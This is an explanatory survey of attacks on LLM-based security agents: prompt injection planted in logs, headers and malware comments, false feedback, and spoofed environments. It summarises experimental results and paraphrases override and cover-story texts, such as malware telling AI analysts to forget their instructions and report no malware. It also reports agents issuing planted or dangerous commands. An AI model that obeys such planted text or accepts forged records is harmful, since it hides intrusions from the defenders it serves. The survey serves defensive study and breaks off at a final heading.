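# Prompt injection, false feedback and spoofed environments against LLM-based security agents

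## What security agents do and how an adversary reaches them

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting what comes next. An agent combines an LLM with software that connects it to tools, so that it can run commands, search logs or send web requests and then choose its next step from the results. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions and permissions, and runs the loop that keeps the work going. Some security agents defend computer systems. Others attack them, usually with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

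Much of what a security agent reads comes from an adversary. Logs record the requests intruders sent, a malware sample contains whatever its author put there, and an agent testing a website learns about it mostly from the site's replies. An adversary who expects a language model to read this material can tailor it to the model.

### Six kinds of work

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) catalogues 274 papers on agents in security, and most of the examples below come from it. Alert triage is done by a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of intrusion. A typical task is to decide whether an account that logged in from two countries within an hour needs a human analyst's attention. The triage system CORTEX divides this job among agents that analyse behaviour, gather evidence and reach a verdict. In malware analysis,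 the agent works out what a suspicious program does. Often the program's author has removed the original names of functions and variables. ReCopilot, a model trained for this job, helps analysts recover those names and reconstruct readable code.

A code-review agent might need to check whether text from a web form can reach a database unchecked. RepoAudit traces such data flows through a software project and then tests whether the program could ever follow the path it found. Incident response begins after someone confirms an intrusion. The agent reconstructs how the intruder got in and proposes or carries out containment, such as disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. IRCopilot divides this work into roles modelled on those of human response teams.

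IT operations is only partly security work, but it belongs in the group because its agents read the same logs and often have wider permissions. When an online shop's checkout slows down, the agent searches the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a system records about itself), finds the faulty component and restarts or repairs it. AIOpsLab, a test environment that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes, deploys a set of small services, introduces faults into them and evaluates how agents handle the whole incident. A penetration-testing agent receives the address of a target and tries to break in. It scans the target, guesses at a flaw, tries to exploit it and reads the reply. PentestGPT keeps a tree of its tasks to track its progress through a long attempt.

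The survey by Shahriar and colleagues rates agents' autonomy from Level 0, where the agent only recommends, to Level 3, where it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human approval. Offensive agents rank higher than defensive ones, most of which keep a person in the loop. The survey attributes this to a deliberate choice in favour of explainability and control of operational risk, since defensive agents are often capable of more autonomy. The level strongly affects what an attacker can achieve by manipulating the agent. A triage assistant that only recommends can give a tired analyst bad advice, while a response agent with its own permissions can disconnect the wrong server.

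### The agent loop

Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's work into eight stages, from perceiving the task to reflecting on the result. A shorter notation is enough to show where an adversary gets in. Let g be the goal, meaning the task together with the standing instructions from the developer and user. Let h_t be the history up to step t. The agent, written π, picks an action:

a_t = π(g, h_t)

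The environment returns an observation o_t, which might be a log line, a file, a web page or the output of a command. The harness adds both to the history:

h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, o_t)

The next action depends on the longer history, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of budget.

In these attacks the adversary can influence only o_t, not g or π. That is still a strong position, for two reasons. First, an observation stays in the history, so a falsehood at step 3 can still affect the choice at step 30 unless the agent re-examines it or the harness drops it. Second, although the notation separates g and h_t, the harness passes them to the model as a single run of text with markers between the parts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to this arrangement, in which trusted instructions and untrusted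 observations share one context and nothing enforces a difference in privilege between them.

### One incident, three manipulations

In an invented case, a company's billing server starts sending data to an unfamiliar outside address at night. A monitoring rule raises an alert, and a response agent must decide whether this is an intrusion and, if so, contain it. There is an intruder, who came in through the billing website.

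The agent first reads the website's log. In one request, the intruder replaced the browser's name with a fake note from the security team, instructing the reader to close the alert. This is prompt injection. o_t contains an order, and the attack works if the model treats that order as part of g. The rest of the log is accurate, and even this entry records a request that the intruder really sent.

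Now suppose the intruder leaves out the order and instead uses control of the server to add a log entry attributing the outside connection to the nightly backup. The agent closes the alert because that is the right response to a backup. This is false feedback, an observation that misreports the state of the world or the result of an action. It can also come after the agent has acted. For example, the agent sends the server a command to stop a suspicious process, and the server returns a confirmation while the process keeps running.

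A careful agent would check the backup story by listing the running processes, looking up the backup schedule and inspecting the program file. If the intruder has prepared for this, each query returns an answer that fits the story. The agent is then in a spoofed environment, where o_t, o_{t+1} and the observations after them are false and agree with one another. Suppose that records from a clean server nearly always look normal, and that an unaltered record from a compromised server would look normal one time in ten. Three independent records that all look normal raise the odds that the server is clean by a factor of about 1,000. If the intruder could have written all three, they would look normal whether or not the server was clean, and the factor drops to about one. An agent that still treats the records as independent becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion with each check.

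These categories overlap. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "adversarial task contamination" for any artifact that an adversary adds to the environment while the task itself stays the same, including some prompt injections. Its example of contamination without an instruction is a forged log entry marked "remediated", which may end an investigation without telling the agent to stop. If the entry also said "no further action needed", it would be both a false report and nearly an instruction. A forged message from an administrator requesting an exemption is fully both. The difference between false feedback and a spoofed environment is also a matter of degree, since two forged records that agree already form a small spoofed environment.

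The distinction still matters because it affects what a defence can look for. A filter that searches observations for commands can find one in the browser field, but the backup entry contains only a false statement that would be ordinary if it were true.

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies hostile web content differently, into six types according to what it exploits or corrupts. For example, content injection traps exploit the gap between what a person sees on a page and what a machine parses, while semantic manipulation traps corrupt an agent's reasoning and its internal checks. The billing server's forged backup entry would fit best under semantic manipulation, and a hidden instruction on a web page would be content injection.

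### From hidden text on web pages to hijacked agents

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured the attacker as a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that someone other than the user could attack by placing instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, such as a web page or an email. They called this indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, a web page contained text that was invisible to human visitors but changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the chatbot open beside the page. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running somebody else's code, because a model that can call tools may carry out instructions it reads in the text.

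Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which set in advance which part of the input is a command and which is data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model has no separate channels for commands and data and only predicts the next token, or piece of text. He therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputy flaws can be fixed, but David C expects that for language models only their likelihood and impact can be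 reduced. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse".

Research has since moved from chatbots towards agents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers that had appeared by October 2025, 37 of which presented attacks. Of these, 20 used the indirect route and 28 needed no access to the model's internals. The same team tested eight defences and found none that protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast. Some defences that limit the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent. Others suppressed what the agent observed, and had done well on earlier benchmarks because those seldom included tasks that required the agent to act on its observations. This last finding is the most troubling for security agents, because a triage agent that ignores its logs is hard to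 manipulate but can't do triage.

### The two adversarial positions

An adversary may be an intruder trying to mislead a defender's agent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes a fairly weak intruder, an outsider with no password or foothold in the network who can only send traffic to public services. Even this outsider writes a good deal of what the defender later reads, including the web addresses requested, the browser name, the body of each request and the usernames tried at a login page. Delivering the attack takes no extra effort because the defender's systems log this text by design. An intruder who has taken over a machine can also control its local logs, its files and the output of any command the agent runs there. The author of a malware sample controls every byte of it, and someone who submits code for review controls the comments and names as well as the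 program.

In the other position, a defender misleads an attacker's agent. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) studies a defender who controls the replies of a decoy endpoint, a web address with no legitimate use that sits beside the real application. The attacker's agent has no access to the target's source code, configuration or logs, so it must infer nearly everything from the replies it receives. A defender who already owns the target can build a spoofed environment with little effort by setting up decoy systems, whereas an intruder must first take over a machine.

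Neither adversary can inspect the opposing agent. Pandey and Bhujang's outsider knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere, but not how its instructions are worded. The defender in AgentTrap cannot see the attacking agent's prompts, its internal state or the computer it runs on. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets the same limit in a more general model, in which the adversary alters what tools return but cannot read the system prompt or the model's weights.

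The defender of a decoy sees each request from the attacking agent and can tailor the next reply to it. An outside intruder usually gets no such feedback and must guess from indirect signs, such as whether a stolen account still works. Many experiments model an even more limited adversary. Golinelli and colleagues, for instance, showed every model the same traps and did not adapt them to the agent's behaviour. They note that an adaptive attacker, or an agent instructed to distrust its surroundings, would change the results.

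Either the agent's operator or the adversary trying to mislead the agent can be benign or malicious. The agents in AgentLSD are benign testers, and the adversary wants them to miss a real flaw or report a false one. A company that hires a penetration tester may also have decoys that mislead the tester's agent exactly as they would a criminal's.

### Four outcomes

A manipulated agent can miss a threat, refuse or stall, waste effort, or take a harmful action. Studies often report a single attack success rate, the share of trials in which the adversary got the desired result. That figure means little unless readers know which of these outcomes it counts.

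A missed threat is a real attack that the agent judges harmless or omits from its report. In the invented incident, the agent closes the alert and the data keeps flowing out. Pandey and Bhujang found that manipulated incident summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down, and rarely called it benign, so a check for the word "benign" would have caught very few of them.

An agent that refuses or stalls ends without a result. Text in the observation may lead the model to decline the task, or the agent may loop until its budget runs out. Researchers have rarely studied attacks on availability. Wang and colleagues count two among their 37 attack papers.

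Wasted effort means the agent finishes, but later and at greater cost. Golinelli and colleagues measured this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice application to obtain a secret string that proves success. Agents that succeeded despite a trap typically needed about 20 more turns, whereas most successes without a trap took 10 to 30 turns in total. The extra turns are a nuisance for a company that pays by the token, and during a live intrusion the delay gives the intruder more time.

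An agent can lose time without accepting anything false. Zhan and colleagues had agents follow references through a network of scientific papers into which they had inserted fake papers that pointed back to one another in loops. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, entered the loops in 94.6% of runs. In a separate test with false passages among its search results, 58% of the verdicts it gave were confident and wrong. Across the five models tested, resistance to one kind of attack did not predict resistance to the other. Llama-3-70B seemed almost immune to the loops, entering them in 5.6% of runs, but only because it rarely followed references. In seven of the eight runs where it did, it entered the loops. An agent that does very little will look robust in any such test. These are old models and the task was not a security task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current security agents.

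A harmful action damages the people the agent works for. The response agent might isolate a healthy payment server because forged records make it look infected. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which misleading telemetry steered operations agents into compromising their own clusters. In AgentTrap, some attacking agents gave the decoy their own API keys, the credentials that give access to a paid service. This outcome depends on permissions more than the others do, since an agent that can only write summaries cannot isolate anything itself, though it may still persuade a person to do so.

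What counts as success depends on the adversary's position. A defender who keeps an attacking agent busy for an hour gains something even if the agent never reveals a secret. An intruder usually benefits most when a defending agent misses the threat, because then nobody looks for the intruder.

### What conventional alarms watch for

Here, "conventional alarms" means four kinds of detector. Signature rules match data against patterns from known attacks. Login monitors count failed passwords or flag sign-ins from unusual places, malware detectors examine files and program behaviour, and traffic monitors compare traffic with its usual level. All four check for something an authorised user would not normally do.

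A manipulated agent may do none of these things. The response agent that isolates the healthy payment server, for example, signs in with its own valid account, calls a tool that its owners gave it for this purpose and sends a correctly formed request. The log shows a successful containment. No password fails, no malicious program runs, and the command is one the agent issues on ordinary days. The fault is in the reason for the command, which none of the four alarms checks. A missed threat leaves even less to detect, because the agent's error is a failure to act. The original intrusion may still set off alarms, but the agent's job is to decide which of those alarms matter.

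The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that faults in ordinary software tend to show explicit symptoms with well-defined signatures, whereas attacks on language models often cause context-dependent failures that standard metrics do not capture. It recommends that operators record where retrieved material came from, whether a tool's output has the expected form, and whether text that should be data has started to read like instructions. The last check would help against the forged note in the browser field but not against the false backup entry, which has the right form and gives no orders.

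The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, suggests live monitoring of the agent, alerts for unusual or unauthorised behaviour, and a way to halt the agent. ASD (2026) also lists logs of actions and their outcomes. David C adds that an attacker who cannot see the agent's instructions will probably need several attempts, and the early ones may leave failed tool calls that a defender can investigate. This helps most against prompt injection by an outsider, because in a spoofed environment the adversary writes the replies and can make every call appear to succeed.

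## Instructions hidden in logs and alerts

### From a web request to an analyst's summary

In the invented billing-server case, the intruder puts a fake note in the User-Agent header, the line of a web request that identifies the browser and its version. The note passes through four stages on its way to an analyst.

First, the web server writes the request to its log. The server supplies the time, the sender's network address and the result code, but it copies the requested address and the User-Agent from the request. A collector then forwards the entry to a central store, usually a security information and event management system (SIEM), where analysts can search records from the whole organisation. When an alert fires or an analyst asks a question, the harness fetches the matching entries, turns them into text and adds them to the model's context, where the note sits alongside the developer's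 instructions. The model then writes a summary, and the analyst may act on it without opening the original log entry.

*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs for Google's cloud customers. Tenable's researchers sent a request to a mock victim's application with instructions in the User-Agent header. They wrote the header so that it appeared to close the log field early, which made the rest of the header look like text from outside the entry. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included the researchers' phishing link. The interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded the prompt details.

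Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google had fixed it by March 2025. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the fix stops log summaries from showing clickable links. This addresses the phishing link, but the model presumably still reads the header, which could affect what the summary says about the attack.

The logging works correctly at each of these stages. An investigator needs the exact text an intruder sent, because a strange web address or header may be the only trace of an attempted attack. A logger that dropped suspicious text would destroy evidence, and intruders could learn to trigger the deletion. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, argue that cloud providers should record such strings faithfully and that investigation reports should show them too. The danger comes from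 giving the log to an LLM that may follow instructions it finds there.

Logs can remain faithful records even with some limits on what they store. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can read its own logs to troubleshoot problems. OpenClaw copied two request headers into those logs unchanged, and an outsider could fit nearly 15 KB of text into them, far more than a browser needs to identify itself. A length limit would have restricted what an outsider could plant while removing little that investigators need, as would escaping, which marks special characters so that software treats them as ordinary text. In the test, OpenClaw recognised the planted text and refused to act on it, and its maintainers have since patched the flaw. This case and Tenable's were both demonstrations by researchers, and neither account reports criminal use of the flaw.

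### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text changes a model's judgement. For each condition they generated 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk). They then added one of four kinds of text to a field of each malicious entry that an attacker could control:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
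- A persona hijack is a false claim of authority, such as a note from a supposed security team lead who has already approved the entry.
- Context manipulation forges structure. For example, the text imitates the marker that ends a log and adds a fake verdict after it.
- An obfuscated payload presents an order as if it were encoded data.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran each task under four defence modes, for 48 conditions in all. The naive mode joins the fields into one text. Structured prompting puts each field inside tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. Sanitisation adds a filter that replaces likely injection phrases. This filter is much simpler than dedicated screening systems such as AIOpsShield and SecureCAI. Constrained output combines structured prompting with a fixed answer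 format, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

In classification, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. In remediation, it succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or advised against escalation. In summarization, it succeeded if the summary accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the log contradicted. The table gives the success rates for false authority and forged structure, the two kinds of text that often worked.

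| Task and planted text | Naive | Structured prompting | Sanitisation | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarisation, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarisation, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
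| Remediation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never worked in classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Obfuscated payloads always failed, but Pandey and Bhujang made them by putting a prefix that looked like an encoding label in front of a readable override. They did not encode the text itself, so the result is little evidence about encoded instructions in general.

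Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% in the naive mode to 11.8% with constrained output. These averages include the obfuscated payloads, which never worked, and the direct overrides, which rarely did. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to 24%. These figures are more useful to a defender, since an adversary who knows the field would not use the other two kinds of text.

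Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries in undefended classification, but they suppressed none when tested on GPT-4o-mini. Results from older models predicted GPT-4o-mini's behavior poorly, and its results may be just as unreliable for predicting how its successors behave.

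### Summaries that leave out the attack

Manipulated summaries are hard to catch because they seldom describe an attack as benign. In the clearest case, undefended summarisation with forged structure, Pandey and Bhujang found an explicit benign label in 0% of summaries, yet 96% accepted the planted text, omitted the attack or softened it. Even if the intruder's request matched a signature rule, the analyst would be reading a summary that plays the match down.

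The forged structure probably caused most of the 96%, even if GPT-4o-mini sometimes writes poor summaries without it. The obfuscated payloads also added irrelevant text to malicious entries, but none of the resulting summaries counted as a success for the attacker.

The 0% is harder to interpret. Pandey and Bhujang report this rate for forged structure in summarisation under every defence, yet they print one successful example, a summary saying that an entry about an SQL injection attempt "has been classified as benign." They apparently counted only a formal label and ignored the word "benign" in running text. Searching for the word might therefore catch some of these summaries, but it would miss any that leave the attack out. Comparing the summary with the entry would be safer. For instance, if a signature rule found SQL injection in the request, the summary should mention it.

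### Why constrained output sometimes did worse

False authority claims succeeded in 15% of classification cases under structured prompting and 33% under constrained output, even though constrained output includes structured prompting. With 120 malicious entries per condition, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the output constraint applies only after the model has read the claim, and that a binary choice then tips more decisions towards benign.

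The first part of this would explain why constrained output brought no improvement, but not why it did worse. If the prompt was the same in both modes, the model read the same claim with the same warning. The second part doesn't fit the method, which gives the model three labels, including "suspicious". If the limit applies after the model has answered, the extra failures must arise when software converts the answer into a label. For example, an answer that described the attack but also mentioned the supposed approval might have become "benign". Alternatively, the prompts may have differed, perhaps because only one listed the permitted labels. The model's raw answers would show which explanation is correct.

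Constrained output clearly beat structured prompting in summarisation against both kinds of text. It did worse only against false authority claims, in classification and, by a smaller margin, in remediation. A defender can conclude that limiting a model to a short list of permitted answers does not replace checking the claim itself.

### Newer models and better cover stories

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was released in 2024. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a comparison of models on security incident analysis, found it the weakest at ordinary alert triage. It judged 75% of one set of alerts correctly, against 96% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and only 51.4% of a second set. It tended to mistake harmless alerts for threats, so the false authority claims, which succeeded 68% of the time, had to overcome that bias.

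Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran the closest test on current models. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and had two Gemini models triage its alerts, telling them to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed strings that resembled instructions caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close only one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none.

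Canale then had another model write the planted text and try again after seeing each verdict. Without any planted text, Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 attack cases, and Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28. Of the remaining cases, the attacking model got Flash-lite to close 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. It got Gemini 4 to close 17%, only about four cases, on the first attempt, and up to three more attempts added none.

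The successful texts were cover stories and gave no orders. One described a debugger as authorised by the operations team for an urgent fix, and another put a ticket number in a justification field. They count as false feedback here, although they exploit the same deference to authority as Pandey and Bhujang's false notes. Warning the model to treat fields as data does little against them, because a cover story is data, and an analyst would normally want the model to consider a stated reason.

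An outsider would probably do worse than Canale's attacker. Outsiders rarely see the verdict, so the first-attempt rates are the fairer comparison. Writing to some of the fields, such as a program's location or command line, also requires a foothold on a machine.

Canale's results also show that a second record can expose an attack even when the model dismisses the first. In the complete system, rare and high-risk alerts went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4. The attacking model targeted seven of these and hid none. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert twice, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Pandey and Bhujang judged the model's answer to one entry at a time, so their success rates overstate the chance of hiding a whole intrusion that leaves traces elsewhere.

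### Planted text must first reach the model

Many log tools search a store and pass only the best matches to the model, so a planted entry has no effect unless the search selects it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a log summariser of this type with five small open models over 2,250 runs. The planted text was designed to make the summary list the attacker's email address as the incident contact. This worked in 16.1% of all runs.

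Nearly all of these successes came from small batches. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs with ten log entries, one of them planted, and in 55.6% when the planted entry resembled the security events the analyst had asked about. Those two conditions account for about 290 of the 362 successes. In some batches of 50 or 100 entries, the search never selected the planted one, so a success rate of zero there does not show that the model resisted the attack. In other large batches, the planted entry reached the model every time and still had no effect.

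A defender can't rely on large batches for protection, because analysts narrow their searches to a few suspicious records and a small organisation may only have a few. An attacker can also repeat the planted entry. In batches of ten, repetition reduced the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the copies as noise. A single planted entry never succeeded in larger batches, but repetition raised the rate to 14.0% in batches of 50 and 1.2% in batches of 100.

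### Agents that can run commands

Pandey and Bhujang's model could only produce text, so the worst result was bad advice. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running cloud and shell commands and planted 32 instructions in error logs, build output and similar records. The test harness intercepted every command before it could run. When the prompt allowed the agent to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

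Disguised instructions were more effective here too. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials of one case, but in all five trials of another it followed a command that cited a fake operating procedure. The log format also hid instructions from commercial filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 planted texts and Google's Model Armor flagged none, although both caught the same texts without the surrounding log format.

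Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 71.9% of trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4%. It issued none in 50 trials on ten harmless control records, so the planted text seems to have influenced it anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

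Some models issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44% of trials on the harmless records, some of which described repairs that staff had already completed. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes, these errors disappeared for every model. The same instruction reduced the rate at which models issued planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued them in 30% of trials. However, an agent given this instruction no longer repairs anything.

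Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, state that an agent has to distinguish a log that describes an attack from one that contains orders from the attacker. Their unguarded 14-billion-parameter model flagged only 50 of 200 hostile log inputs (25%). Most of these inputs came from general collections of harmful requests, which a model might reasonably not regard as injections, so this detection rate is a weak estimate of how often a model would detect an order to ignore an intrusion.

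The same route exists outside security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* covers research by the company Tenet on Sentry, a service that collects application errors. An attacker can submit a fake error containing commands, and a coding agent can't distinguish it from a real crash. The AIOpsDoom attack uses forged telemetry to lead IT operations agents to a harmful remedy.

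### How decoys add hostile text

Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that starts an investigation only when someone touches a decoy, a cloud storage bucket containing fake financial files and credentials. Legitimate users have no reason to open the bucket, so the agent wastes little time on ordinary activity, but almost all the text that visitors add to the resulting records comes from suspected intruders. The sessions are also short and narrowly relevant, similar to the small batches in which the Emerging Evaluations Project found that planted text worked best.

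The agent reads up to nine fields from each event. The cloud provider sets seven of them, including the time, the network address and the account, and the visitor chooses the other two, the User-Agent and the name of the requested file. If the decoy also permits uploads, an intruder who suspects that a model will read the records can upload files with messages to the model in their names.

Manivannan and Alharthi use only the provider's fields to group events into sessions, so an intruder can't manipulate the grouping with a crafted file name. They also specify two protections they have not built. Software would shorten and escape the visitor's text and mark it as data before the model saw it, and any code that correlates events would compare only hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints of the text. Marking text as data is close to structured prompting, which still let 75% of forged-structure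 attacks through in Pandey and Bhujang's summarisation test. Escaping might work better against forged markers, because it would stop them from resembling real ones.

The prototype fully reconstructed nine of ten staged incidents, and every factual statement in its reports had a source in the evidence. None of the incidents included planted instructions, and the paper has unfilled placeholders for the model names, so it offers no evidence on how well the agent resists injection. Requiring a source for every statement would not be enough protection, since a report that repeats a false claim from a file name can cite the file name. The agent's tools can only look up information, which limits the immediate damage to a misleading report. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that if the same output triggered automatic containment, a successful injection could misdirect the response.

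## Text in malware and source code aimed at AI analysts

Someone who writes malware, or a software library that a company wants reviewed, can put a message to the model anywhere in the file, whereas an outsider who plants text in a log can fill only a few fields. The message may be meant to make the model falsely report that the code is harmless, end the analysis by refusing to continue, or run hostile code.

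### How text in a file reaches the model

Some of the text in a program file has no effect when the program runs. In a script, this includes the comments, which are notes that programmers leave for one another. Compilers discard comments, but compiled programs still contain strings, which are pieces of text that the code can display or use. Strings that the code never uses also have no effect.

This inert text reaches the model through an analysis pipeline, which first extracts readable text from the sample. From a script it may take the whole file or only the beginning, and from a compiled program it usually takes the strings and sometimes a reconstruction of the code. The harness combines this text with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. Software converts the model's answer into a verdict, which the pipeline may use to block or release the file. *Ignore all instructions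 and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by Cisco's threat research group Talos, attributes the weakness to this combined prompt, which mixes instructions and data in the same way that makes other prompt injection possible.

Older methods of obstructing analysis hide the code, as when a packer compresses or encrypts a program so that analysts can't easily read it. A message to a model, however, has to be readable when it reaches the model. Skynet, a malware prototype uploaded anonymously to the scanning service VirusTotal in June 2025, combines the two approaches. Its author encrypted most of the program's strings but included a message telling the model to forget all earlier instructions and reply that it had detected no malware.

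Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message and continued the analysis when researchers gave them the sample. The message was a direct override, the kind of text that also did poorly in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiments. Check Point could only guess at the sample author's motive and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

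### Comments that describe malware as harmless

FRUITSHELL is a simple script that connects a victim's Windows computer to an attacker, who can then send it commands. In a two-line comment at the top, its author tells AI models that they need not analyse the file and that it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code to do this. The instruction to skip the file is prompt injection, while the claim about prime numbers is false feedback and could mislead even a model that never obeys instructions in files.

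Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type. The Talos study covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families that Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text, possibly this one, to an instructor who teaches authorised attackers.

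The copying shows that several malware authors expect a language model to read their files. It is weak evidence that the comment works, because an author can add the two lines with little effort and without testing them.

In Talos's own tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so a typical comment probably does worse. Even a much lower success rate could help an attacker, but the comment also makes the script easier to find. A defender can find all ten scripts that share the FRUITSHELL comment with a single text search. The comment also doesn't hide the script's behaviour from detectors that monitor running programs.

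### Misleading comments in code review

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) contains a larger experiment on the same problem. Cloudflare runs customers' code on its Workers service and uses language models to check it for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers. The comments described the code as legitimate and safe, in English and several other languages.

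To measure the effect of such comments, Cloudflare took 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for disguising the source of internet traffic. The researchers inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments at random places in each script and asked seven models, which the report does not name, for a verdict. They made 18,400 requests in total.

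The effect depended heavily on the model. With 20 comments, one model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while another's rose from 65% to 75%. The average across all seven models was 68% without comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. The rise at 1,000 comments apparently occurred because several models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

Cloudflare puts more weight on the share of the file that the comments occupy. The models detected 67% of the malicious scripts when there were no comments, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than half. Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle comments are the most effective, but file size probably explains much of this pattern. Twenty comments make up a tiny share of a large file and a substantial share of a small one, and the models missed most of the large malicious files even without comments.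 The table shows detection rates for files of similar size.

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, 20 comments changed the detection rate by about seven percentage points at most, and that largest change comes from only three scripts. The five-point drop among the largest files may be real, but file size made a much greater difference. None of the models could process more than 2.8 MB at once, so any file over 3 MB was cut off. Cloudflare found that the models also missed malicious code within that limit when thousands of lines from legitimate software libraries surrounded it. An attacker would therefore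 gain far more from padding a file than from adding comments to label it safe.

Attackers have also tried padding with text. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a published JavaScript package whose main file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious code.

Cloudflare's experiment has two limitations. All the scripts were malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged every file would have scored 100%. The model that started at 90% may have been good at spotting abuse or just prone to flagging files. Cloudflare also generated the inserted comments by script and warns that a real attacker's text could be subtler. In Canale's tests on alert triage, cover stories tailored to the case worked better than fixed strings, and the same may be true of source code.

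Cloudflare recommends removing comments before passing code to a model, and replacing variable names with neutral ones so that a reassuring name can't influence the model's output. Removing comments should work well against FRUITSHELL, but it wouldn't remove a message stored as a string, as in Skynet. The pipeline should also record any comment addressed to AI reviewers before deleting it, since such comments are suspicious.

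### Whether such text is always detectable

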